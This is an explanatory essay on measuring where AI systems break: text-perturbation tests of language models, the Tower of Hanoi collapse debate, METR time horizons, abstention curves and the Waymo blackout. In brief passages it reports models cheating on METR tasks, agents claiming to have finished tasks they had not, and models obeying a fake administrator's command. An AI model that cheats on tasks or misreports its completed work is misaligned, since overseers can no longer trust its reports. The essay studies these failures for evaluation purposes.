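*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applied a relative threshold to language models under seven kinds of stress. The study started from the 100 school mathematics problems used for GSM-Symbolic. A language model wrote 5,673 altered versions, and automatic checks accepted 4,473 of them. Six of the stresses should leave the answer unchanged. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the correct response is to refuse or point out the problem.

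Each stress has five levels, assigned after the text was written. For most stresses, a program measured how much of the text had changed and assigned the question to the matching level, regardless of the level the researcher had requested. This is useful because a language model asked for a heavy paraphrase may produce a light one.

The Collapse Point is the first level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's baseline. The table gives it for each stress.

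| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | None | None | None | None |
| Typing errors and other noise | None | None | None | Level 2 |
| Changed formatting | None | None | None | None |
| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | Level 1 | None |
| Padding with background detail | None | None | Level 3 | None |
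| Conflicting instructions | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 5 |

The models had different weaknesses, which a single average would have hidden. GPT-4o mini collapsed when the problem contained irrelevant sentences, while Phi-4-mini, a weaker model, did not. All four models eventually collapsed when given conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command.

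The relative threshold affects these results as it affects A and B. Under conflicting instructions, GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 2 and Phi-4-mini at level 4. Phi-4-mini collapsed later because it had to stay above only 58%, compared with 71% for GPT-4o mini. Golsefid also reports "Stability", a form of accuracy that gives more weight to questions with more changed text. By that measure, GPT-4o mini did better on the same test, scoring 0.69 to Phi-4-mini's 0.56.

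The five levels of unanswerable questions are different kinds of question, not increasing amounts of one stress. Level 1 leaves out essential information, level 2 cites made-up evidence, level 3 asks for something nobody can know yet, level 4 involves a made-up entity and level 5 rests on an impossible premise. Models correctly rejected 92 to 95% of the questions with missing information. Phi-4-mini rejected 47% of those with impossible premises, but the three commercial models rejected only 7 to 8% and usually did the arithmetic as though nothing was wrong. If Golsefid had numbered the impossible premises as level 1, all four models would have collapsed at level 1 with the same answers.

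The numbering also affects the paper's main chart, which combines all seven stresses. Accuracy holds up fairly well through level 4, then drops sharply at level 5, where o4-mini scores 65% and the others 41 to 46%. Golsefid attributes the drop to the impossible premises. That is plausible for the commercial models, though conflicting instructions also hurt two of them most at level 5. It can't be right for Phi-4-mini, which scored 47% on impossible premises but averaged 41% over all level-5 questions, so the other stresses must have pulled its average down.

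The size of the effect depends on how many questions of each kind are at level 5, but the paper gives only a total for each stress. Even if o4-mini got 97% of the other level-5 questions right, impossible premises would have to make up more than a third of that level to bring its average down to 65%. Unanswerable questions of all five kinds make up under 9% of the test. The mix of questions evidently changes between levels, so the combined line doesn't show how accuracy falls under any one stress.

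Each combination of stress and level has about 128 questions on average, and about 78 for the unanswerable ones. With 128 questions, an accuracy near 78% has a margin of error of about seven points. The true margin is probably wider because all the questions derive from the same 100 problems. Collapse Points near the threshold could easily move by a level if the study were repeated.

The unanswerable questions also came with a different prompt, which warned models not to invent answers, so the Collapse Points for those questions compare results under one prompt with a baseline under another. GPT-4o mini judged the responses to those questions, including its own. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is better evidence about the method than about the systems people use now.

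### Severity scales without a common unit

Breaking points for different stresses are hard to compare. Testers measure blur by its width in pixels and typing errors by the share of damaged words, and there is no natural way to convert between them.

Golsefid's measure of changed text shows how hard it is to create a common unit. It compares the original and altered questions character by character:

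change = 1 − 2M/T

M is the number of matching characters, and T is the combined length of both texts. Padding that doubles a question's length scores 0.33 even though it leaves every word intact, while typing errors in 5% of the characters score about 0.05. Golsefid therefore sets different level boundaries for each stress. This makes the levels usable, but it also means a collapse at level 1 from irrelevant sentences isn't necessarily a worse weakness than a collapse at level 3 from padding.

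The same setting can even have opposite effects on two images. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, point out that brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph but easier to see in a dark one. They measure severity by its effect on the picture instead:

v = 1 − VIF, with a minimum of 0

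Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives. Severity runs from 0, for the unaltered image, to 1, when all of that information is gone. The five fixed levels of ImageNet-C cover only part of this range. The researchers average accuracy over the full range and weight every severity equally, though they note that a system for the Arctic might give more weight to heavy snow.

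VIF works only for changes to pixel values, so it can't place a rotated image or a misspelt sentence on the scale. No general formula is likely to solve the problem completely. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance measure that always puts images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels. They prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest of a few examples, one for each label.

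For a particular deployment, an operator can compare different conditions by how rare they are. It could test a system on the foggiest 1% of its records and the worst 1% of the messages it receives, which differ physically but are equally rare. Similarly, Windmann and colleagues leave the limits of their sensor faults adjustable so that a company can match them to its own recorded faults. This approach needs good records, so it can't be used for unprecedented inputs.

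### Curves that recover

The formulas for a breaking point give the first severity at which accuracy is below the threshold. This makes most sense if accuracy keeps falling after that, but sometimes it recovers. In the RULER results, Yarn 7B fell from 29.7% at 4,000 tokens to 23.5% at 8,000, just below 80% of its starting score. By the relative definition, it broke at 8,000 tokens, but at 32,000 it was back at 29.7%. The dip may be chance or a quirk of the questions at 8,000 tokens. Testers could require two consecutive levels below the threshold, though this would sometimes make them report a real failure late.

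Answers to single questions can recover too. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred images at seven increasing strengths and recorded whether a model's answers changed. At the strongest blur, Qwen-3B gave its original answer to 49.2% of the questions, but it had kept that answer at every strength for only 32.2%. The difference is the 17% of questions on which it changed its answer at a milder blur and later changed back. A test at only the strongest blur would have counted those answers as stable.

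A shallow curve also isn't proof of good vision. In the same study, LLaVA-7B lost 12.4 points of accuracy at the strongest blur, compared with 22.8 for Qwen-3B and 28.4 for Qwen-7B, and it kept more of its original answers. A model that hardly uses the image loses little accuracy when the image gets worse, so its breaking point could be high even if its vision is poor.

Combined stresses complicate the definition further. Suppose fog alone lowers a model's accuracy from 100% to 90%, and motion blur alone lowers it to 85%. Neither takes accuracy below a fixed threshold of 80%, but if their effects are independent, the two together lower it to 76.5%. The breaking point is then a line on a chart of fog against blur, which one number for each stress can't describe. The tests of paired text changes showed that the combined loss can be much larger than either loss alone.

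### When the answer disappears

When a severe corruption hides the object completely, crossing the threshold reflects the limits of the image rather than the model. The scoring rule can also cause sudden drops in the score.

As an input degrades, the best available answer often gets vaguer before it disappears. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) asked a Claude model where a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto was taken, at increasing levels of blur. On the clear image, the model named the Togetsukyo Bridge with 90% confidence. With mild blur, it answered only "Kyoto", and its confidence fell to 70% as the blur increased. At a stronger level, it named Lake Como in Italy with 75% confidence. A tester who requires the bridge's name would place the breaking point at the first level of blur, while one who accepts the city would place it several levels later. Neither could tell from the answers alone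 at what level the bridge became unrecognisable.

### Human performance as a reference

One way to find that level is to show people the same images. If most people can still recognise the object, the image still contains enough information, and a model's wrong answer is a real failure. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) made an early comparison of this kind, with 82,880 laboratory trials. Most of the experiments had five or six participants. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to interrupt further processing, and the viewer chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or bottle.

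People and three well-known networks did about equally well on greyscale images and images with changed colours. People did better on the other ten kinds of degradation, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for blur, random noise and rotation. The networks also made different kinds of errors. As images got worse, people spread their guesses over all the categories, while the ResNet-152 network classified almost every image that had strong noise as a bottle.

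Shen and colleagues made a larger comparison with 7,718 online participants and 14 kinds of corruption, using severity measured by lost visual information. They plot one curve for people and one for each model, then calculate two scores. The first shows how closely a model matches people, and the second shows how far it exceeds them:

match = 1 − (area where people lead / area under the human curve)

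superiority = area where the model leads / area under the model's curve

Suppose people scored 96, 95, 93, 90, 80 and 50% at the six levels on the images used for models A and B. If we use sums over the levels instead of areas, A's match score is 0.95 and B's is 0.86. A never outscores people, while B does so only at level 5, where it scores 66% and people score 50%, giving it a superiority score of 0.04. That result might be worth checking, since B could be using a clue that people ignore.

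No model in Shen and colleagues' study matched people in both accuracy and consistency over the whole range of severities, though a few did slightly better than people at particular severities. The method fits curves that can only fall, so it smooths away recoveries like Yarn's.

The gap may depend partly on how networks learn. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained networks on images that imitate how human vision develops. When images were severely degraded, these networks were about twice as accurate as ordinary ones for noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate for defects in image quality.

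Human performance curves are also an imperfect reference. Limiting people to a fifth of a second of viewing time is fair when comparing brains with simple networks, but a driver can look at a sign for longer and from several distances, and would probably do better. The participants in these studies also weren't specialists. Models that read damaged X-rays should be compared with radiologists, who are harder to recruit in large numbers.

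Human performance also isn't an upper limit on how well distorted images can be recognized. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks directly on distorted images, and these networks consistently beat people on the distortion they had trained on, so the images evidently still contained information that people could no longer use. But a network trained on one kind of random noise did no better than guessing on another kind that looks much the same to people.

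Many systems have no useful human curve to compare against. Nobody can forecast the traffic on every road by looking at 96 hours of readings from 862 road sensors, so a person's failure at that task wouldn't show that a fault had destroyed the information. Even where the comparison works, matching people may not be good enough. If drivers can read only half of the signs in the thickest fog, a car that does equally well still misses half, and it may be sensible for both to stop.

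## Is a sudden collapse a fact about the system or about the scoring?

A sudden collapse can come from the system, the scoring, or both. In the best-known example, researchers at Apple found in 2025 that the accuracy of several reasoning models fell to almost zero once puzzles passed a certain size. The scoring contributed to this collapse, because some of the puzzles had no solution and a long answer with one wrong move received no credit. But the models also made errors early in solvable puzzles, long before they reached their output limit.

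### Puzzles of rising size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles that could be enlarged step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of n pieces swap sides in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

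The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. One illegal move made the whole attempt a failure. The researchers collected 25 attempts at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The reasoning models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all date from early 2025.

On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then less near the point of collapse, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. When given the solution method, the models still failed at about the same size on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

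### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the results reflected the design of the experiments. His clearest example was River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so a model that correctly recognised this would still have scored zero. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that a puzzle with N pairs and a boat for k people is solvable only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs from their revised paper.

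Lawsen also argues that long solutions might not fit in the output. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disc solution needs 41,000 tokens, and a 13-disc solution needs 82,000, which is over the limit. The revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 discs. But an eight-disc solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse at that size. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. He quotes one response that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

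That explanation accounts for the shrinking reasoning, but not the wrong moves. With eight discs, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten discs, around move 100 of 1,023. In River Crossing with three pairs, it came as early as move 4 of 11. These errors are the strongest evidence in the original case, because the puzzles are solvable and the answers are short.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. The models did very well in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues object that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. A correct program shows that a model can state the method, but not that it can carry out thousands of moves without a computer. An inability to do so may not matter to a user who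 can run the program.

### How exact scoring creates a cliff

Small error rates compound here as they do for an agent that can't correct its mistakes. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of solving a puzzle that takes T moves is pᵀ.

| Discs | Moves | Solved at 99.9% accuracy per move | Solved at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
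| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |

In the third column, the model is as accurate on the last move as on the first, but adding four discs takes it from solving most puzzles to solving almost none. A tester who saw only the final scores might conclude that the model's reasoning had broken down.

In the table's row for 12 discs, a small gain in accuracy per move raises the score from 2% to 66%, which could look like a new ability appearing suddenly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that scoring can create the same impression as language models get larger. On arithmetic problems, performance seemed to improve abruptly with model size when the scoring required every digit to be right, but much more smoothly when it measured how far each answer was from the correct one.

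For someone who needs the whole answer, the failure is just as real under a smoother measure. If one wrong digit in a bank transfer sends the money to a stranger, exact scoring is the right measure. The smoother score helps explain why failures increase and helps show whether a small improvement might remove them.

### Are the errors independent?

The puzzle results don't fit a model in which every move has the same, independent chance of error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on five discs, which take 31 moves. If "almost perfect" means 24 successes in 25 attempts, its error rate was about 0.13% per move, and at that rate it should have solved eight discs about 71% of the time, but its accuracy had collapsed by eight discs. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 discs, even though it had got past move 100 with ten. Exact scoring explains part of the fall, but errors also became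 more frequent in larger puzzles.

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that sudden collapse on long, repetitive tasks comes from small errors in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The mechanism gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and the resulting errors accumulate. Once their total passes a threshold, the model produces a wrong token.

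Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with independent errors, with both curves set to 50% at a length of 100.

| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | Over 99.9% |
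| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

As errors accumulate, accuracy stays near perfect at first and then falls more steeply, although the mechanism does not change when the drop begins.

To test the formula on the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli asked models for the first c moves with ten discs. They labelled the discs at random so that memorised solutions wouldn't work, and supplied a simple rule for choosing which disc to move. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 showed the same kind of collapse as in the Apple experiments, and the formula fitted it well. It also fitted most results from seven other tasks. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt prescribed a method. The researchers suspect the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

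A good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, since a version of the formula based on uncorrelated noise fits about as well. The researchers chose theirs partly because its values of q are easier to interpret.

The two teams also draw opposite conclusions from the observation that models collapse even when they have the method. Shojaee and colleagues treat the failure to follow known steps as a limit on reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli say that a model with the method has nothing left to reason out, so something else must cause the failure. The teams disagree partly about what "reasoning" means. Both sets of experiments show that these models couldn't reliably carry out long sequences of steps in text.

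The same models could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and fail within 11 in River Crossing, so length alone doesn't explain their failures. Lawsen points out that choosing the next Hanoi move is trivial, so the number of moves is a poor way to compare difficulty across puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are also rarer on the web. They therefore use size to compare results only within one puzzle.

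The formula pᵀ also assumes that no error can be repaired. This is true of an illegal move in a final list, but a model can correct itself while it is still working. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tests that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered from detected errors two to three times as often as ordinary models. But they recovered in only 23% of cases on a visual puzzle test, and on a logic test that relies more on recognising patterns, the ordinary models recovered more often.

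### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses task length to measure a model's breaking point. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time experts in the relevant field typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks involve software. A four-hour task is one that takes an expert four hours, however quickly the model works.

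METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped function, to each model's successes and failures. It can be written as

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the fall. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that b is about 0.58, which means that the odds of success fall by a third each time the task doubles in length.

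This decline is much more gradual than the one in the puzzles. If the model had a constant chance of a fatal error in each minute of a task, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes instead of 27. One likely reason for the difference is that METR combines many kinds of task. An agent might always fail some half-hour tasks and always complete some eight-hour ones. Even if accuracy dropped suddenly within each kind of task, the average would decline gradually because the drops would occur at different task lengths.

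The choice of threshold also affects how much progress the curve shows. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data for its newer set of tasks, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon, hours | 80% horizon, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) |

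Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is twice GPT-5.2's at 50% success, but the two are almost equal at 80%. The new tasks barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon but raised its 80% horizon from 27 minutes to 49. METR (2026) reports much larger changes in other models' 50% horizons, with GPT-5's rising by 55% and those of two GPT-4 versions falling by 35% and 57%.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success threshold is arbitrary, undemanding and doesn't address reliability. Extending METR's curves to 99% success gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 7 seconds on the old tasks and 46 seconds on the new ones, but both figures depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. An employer who needs 99% reliability would therefore have to measure it directly on many short tasks.

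### Too few long tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its limit lay. The interval for its time horizon then ran from 5 to 66 hours. When a model completes nearly every task, a horizon just beyond the longest tasks and one ten times as long can fit the results almost equally well.

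Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of scoring decisions can change the result greatly. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. Someone who wants honest work would count a cheating run as a failure, but that wouldn't show whether the model could have completed the task honestly.

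METR has since added longer tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) announced in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's update also includes tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on these. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

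Human completion times add another source of error, because METR bases a task's length only on the people who completed it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore better evidence about the pace of progress on such tasks than about where any one model starts to fail.

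That pace may not carry over to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that a computer can score every task in the original set, that none requires working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own internal work. He finds that the length of real research tasks models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap.

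### Checks for a real collapse

The most direct way to check whether exact scoring caused a collapse is to give partial credit. In the Tower of Hanoi, testers can report the position of the first error alongside the share of puzzles solved. If the error rate per move stays constant while the share of puzzles solved falls, the collapse comes from the scoring. If the error rate per move jumps, the model is behaving differently on larger puzzles.

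For open-ended work, METR has tried a graded measure called the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on speeding up the training of a small language model, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. GPT-5's apparent progress turned out to be random noise, so graded scores need repeated measurements too.

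Testers can raise the token limit to check whether a model ran out of space. If doubling the limit moves the breaking point, the limit was at least part of the cause. If nothing changes, testers still have to separate wrong answers from answers the model cut short before reaching the limit. They should also record refusals and claims that a puzzle is impossible separately, and use a program to confirm in advance that every puzzle has a solution.

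Testers can also remove the effect of a long output by asking for one move at a time. *LEAD* (2026) includes such a test for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. The model gets the best strategy and the current position, and returns only the next move and the new position. If it makes few errors this way but many when it writes out the full solution, the length of the output is the more likely cause of those errors.

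Repeated runs matter most when a model's success rate is near zero. If a model fails all 25 attempts at a puzzle, its true success rate could still be as high as 11%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The sampling method can also change where a collapse appears. DeepSeek-R1 had already collapsed at eight discs when the randomness in its output was turned off. Shojaee and colleagues, who left the usual randomness on, found that it solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine.

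Increasing severity in smaller steps shows whether accuracy falls as abruptly as it seems to. In the Tower of Hanoi, going from seven discs to eight adds 128 moves, so even a gradual decline can look like a sudden drop. Asking for only the first c moves, as Raju and Netrapalli did, lets testers measure accuracy at any length in between.

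## Is it enough for a system to notice unfamiliar inputs and ask for help?

Asking for help is not enough on its own. It prevents harm only if the system recognises that it needs help and the help arrives before the wait causes trouble. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has had problems with both. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars sent requests for help faster than staff could answer them, and some blocked streets while they waited. In 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones, partly because the software failed to recognise the zones.

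The proposal is sensible. A system that can't handle an input can abstain, which means declining to answer or act, or handing the case to a person. Reaching its breaking point then need not cause harm. The classifier on the foggy coast gets 15.6% of all images wrong, mostly because of the fog. If it hands every foggy image to a person, it gets only 2% of the rest wrong. That person then has to label one image in five, including the foggy ones that the classifier would have got right.

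### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution detection scores inputs by how unlike the training data they seem and flags those that score above a threshold. A simple score uses the classifier's probabilities: if the most likely label gets only 40%, the image may be unfamiliar. Other methods measure how far the network's internal representation of the input is from those of the training examples, or compare the answers of several copies of a model. The copies of ResNet-50 in the random-seed experiment disagreed much more often about objects in unusual settings than about ordinary photographs, so disagreement can be a useful warning.

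All these scores depend on the features the network has learned to detect. A skin-cancer classifier that relies on ink marks may treat an unfamiliar kind of lesion as an ordinary one if a doctor has drawn around it.

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, misses five, and also flags 4,995 familiar ones. Fewer than 2% of the inputs sent to a person are unfamiliar. A stricter threshold would reduce the reviewers' work but miss more unfamiliar inputs.

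### Coverage and the risk-coverage curve

An unfamiliar input isn't always a hard one, and a familiar input can still produce a wrong answer. Selective prediction therefore uses the system's confidence that its answer is right. The system answers if its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Let g(x) be 1 if it answers and 0 if it abstains. With n inputs and a loss ℓ of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one,

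coverage = (1/n) × Σ g(xᵢ)

error rate on accepted inputs = Σ g(xᵢ) × ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) / Σ g(xᵢ)

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Neither coverage nor the error rate on those answers means much alone, since a system that answers one easy question in 1,000 and abstains on the rest can have an error rate of zero.

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on accepted inputs against coverage as the threshold changes. The table gives points on the curves of two hypothetical systems. Each system gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong when it answers them all.

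| Coverage | Errors, system C | Error rate, C | Errors, system D | Error rate, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 30 | 3.8% | 80 | 10% |
| 50% | 5 | 1% | 50 | 10% |

System C's confidence helps identify its errors. If it abstains on the 200 inputs where its confidence is lowest, it avoids 70 errors. System D's confidence works no better than selecting 200 inputs at random, so its curve is flat. A buyer who can accept an error rate of 1% could use C on half of the inputs but couldn't use D at all, although the two systems are equally accurate.

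The curve describes only the inputs used to draw it. If a tester sets the confidence threshold on clear images and the system is later given foggy ones, its confidence may stay high while its accuracy falls. The system then keeps answering and makes many more errors than the curve predicted. If its confidence drops instead, it abstains more often, which is safer but suddenly leaves the people who handle those cases with much more work.

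### Does confidence stay informative?

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models' confidence is often unreliable on difficult inputs. In the blurred bridge example from *Know What You do not Know*, a rule that accepted only answers above 72% confidence would have rejected the model's correct answer, Kyoto, at 70% and accepted its wrong one, Lake Como, at 75%. This example covers only one photograph.

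The agent tests cover many more cases and raise similar doubts. On the varied GAIA tasks, newer agents' confidence generally separated successes from failures no better than older agents' did, and the StressWeb agents often claimed to have finished tasks that they hadn't. Language models also often answer unanswerable questions instead of rejecting them.

Models can also underestimate their own performance, as most of the vision models did when predicting the effect of blur. An operator who relied on those predictions would send people many images that the model could have handled.

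A system's confidence can still be useful, but an operator who plans to rely on abstention should redraw the risk-coverage curve on degraded and unfamiliar inputs and check how many requests for help would result.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The worker gives advice but doesn't take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

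Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It attributes the trouble to a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog and delayed some replies. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's driverless taxi services. Signals began to fail at about noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable problems. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 pm. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice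 of San Francisco.

Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo logged 1,593 stops in the affected area that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, is therefore mistaken when it says in its summary of the hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

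Not all 1,593 stops happened at dark signals. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car, which matches the remaining 4%.

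At least three of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At 5:46 pm, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck, according to messages published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

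Reaching Waymo was difficult as well. City staff called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The calls took nearly three hours in total, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a later Fast Company investigation. The magazine examined hundreds of pages of public records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. The summary also reports that six Waymos blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more blocked a road at Alamo Square. Calls to 911 rose by 40%, but the blackout alone would have caused many of those.

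### How a fleet can fail when every car passes

Suppose a fleet of 5,000 cars has staff who can answer 200 requests for help a minute. On an ordinary evening, each car has a 3% chance of asking for help in any given minute, so about 150 requests arrive each minute and the staff can handle them. If the cars ask independently of one another, the standard deviation is about 12 requests. Chance alone would then almost never overload the staff, because 200 requests is more than four standard deviations above the average.

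Then the power fails, and every car's chance of asking for help rises to 5% at the same time. The staff receive 250 requests each minute, 50 more than they can answer. After an hour the backlog reaches 3,000, and a new request has to wait 15 minutes.

That calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. If a waiting car sends no further requests, the backlog levels off at about 1,000, because the 4,000 cars still moving send the 200 requests a minute that the staff can answer. A fifth of the fleet is then stopped at any moment, each car for about five minutes, and many of those cars may be in intersections.

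Testing one car would not reveal the problem. The car reaches a dark signal, asks for confirmation, gets it within seconds and drives on. It would pass 1,000 such tests in a row, and the rule of three would put a low upper limit on its failure rate. But in those tests help is always available, while in a blackout that depends on how many other cars are asking for it. The fleet has its own breaking point, measured in requests per minute. In this example it is 200, and the operator could find it by simulating the requests without putting any cars on the road.

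Waymo's real capacity for remote help isn't public, and at the hearing the company declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all 70 had been on duty and helping only cars in the blackout area, each would have had about 12 cars.

Stopped cars can also make a backlog worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free particular cars first. That is hard if the system treats each car as independent. He speculates that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage would alone.

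Smith also objects to what a car does while it waits. Engineers sort automated driving into levels, and at level 4 a car must be able to reach a safe state without a human driver. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Unlike a classifier, a car that waits for an answer in the middle of an intersection gets in other people's way.

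### Waymo's changes and its critics

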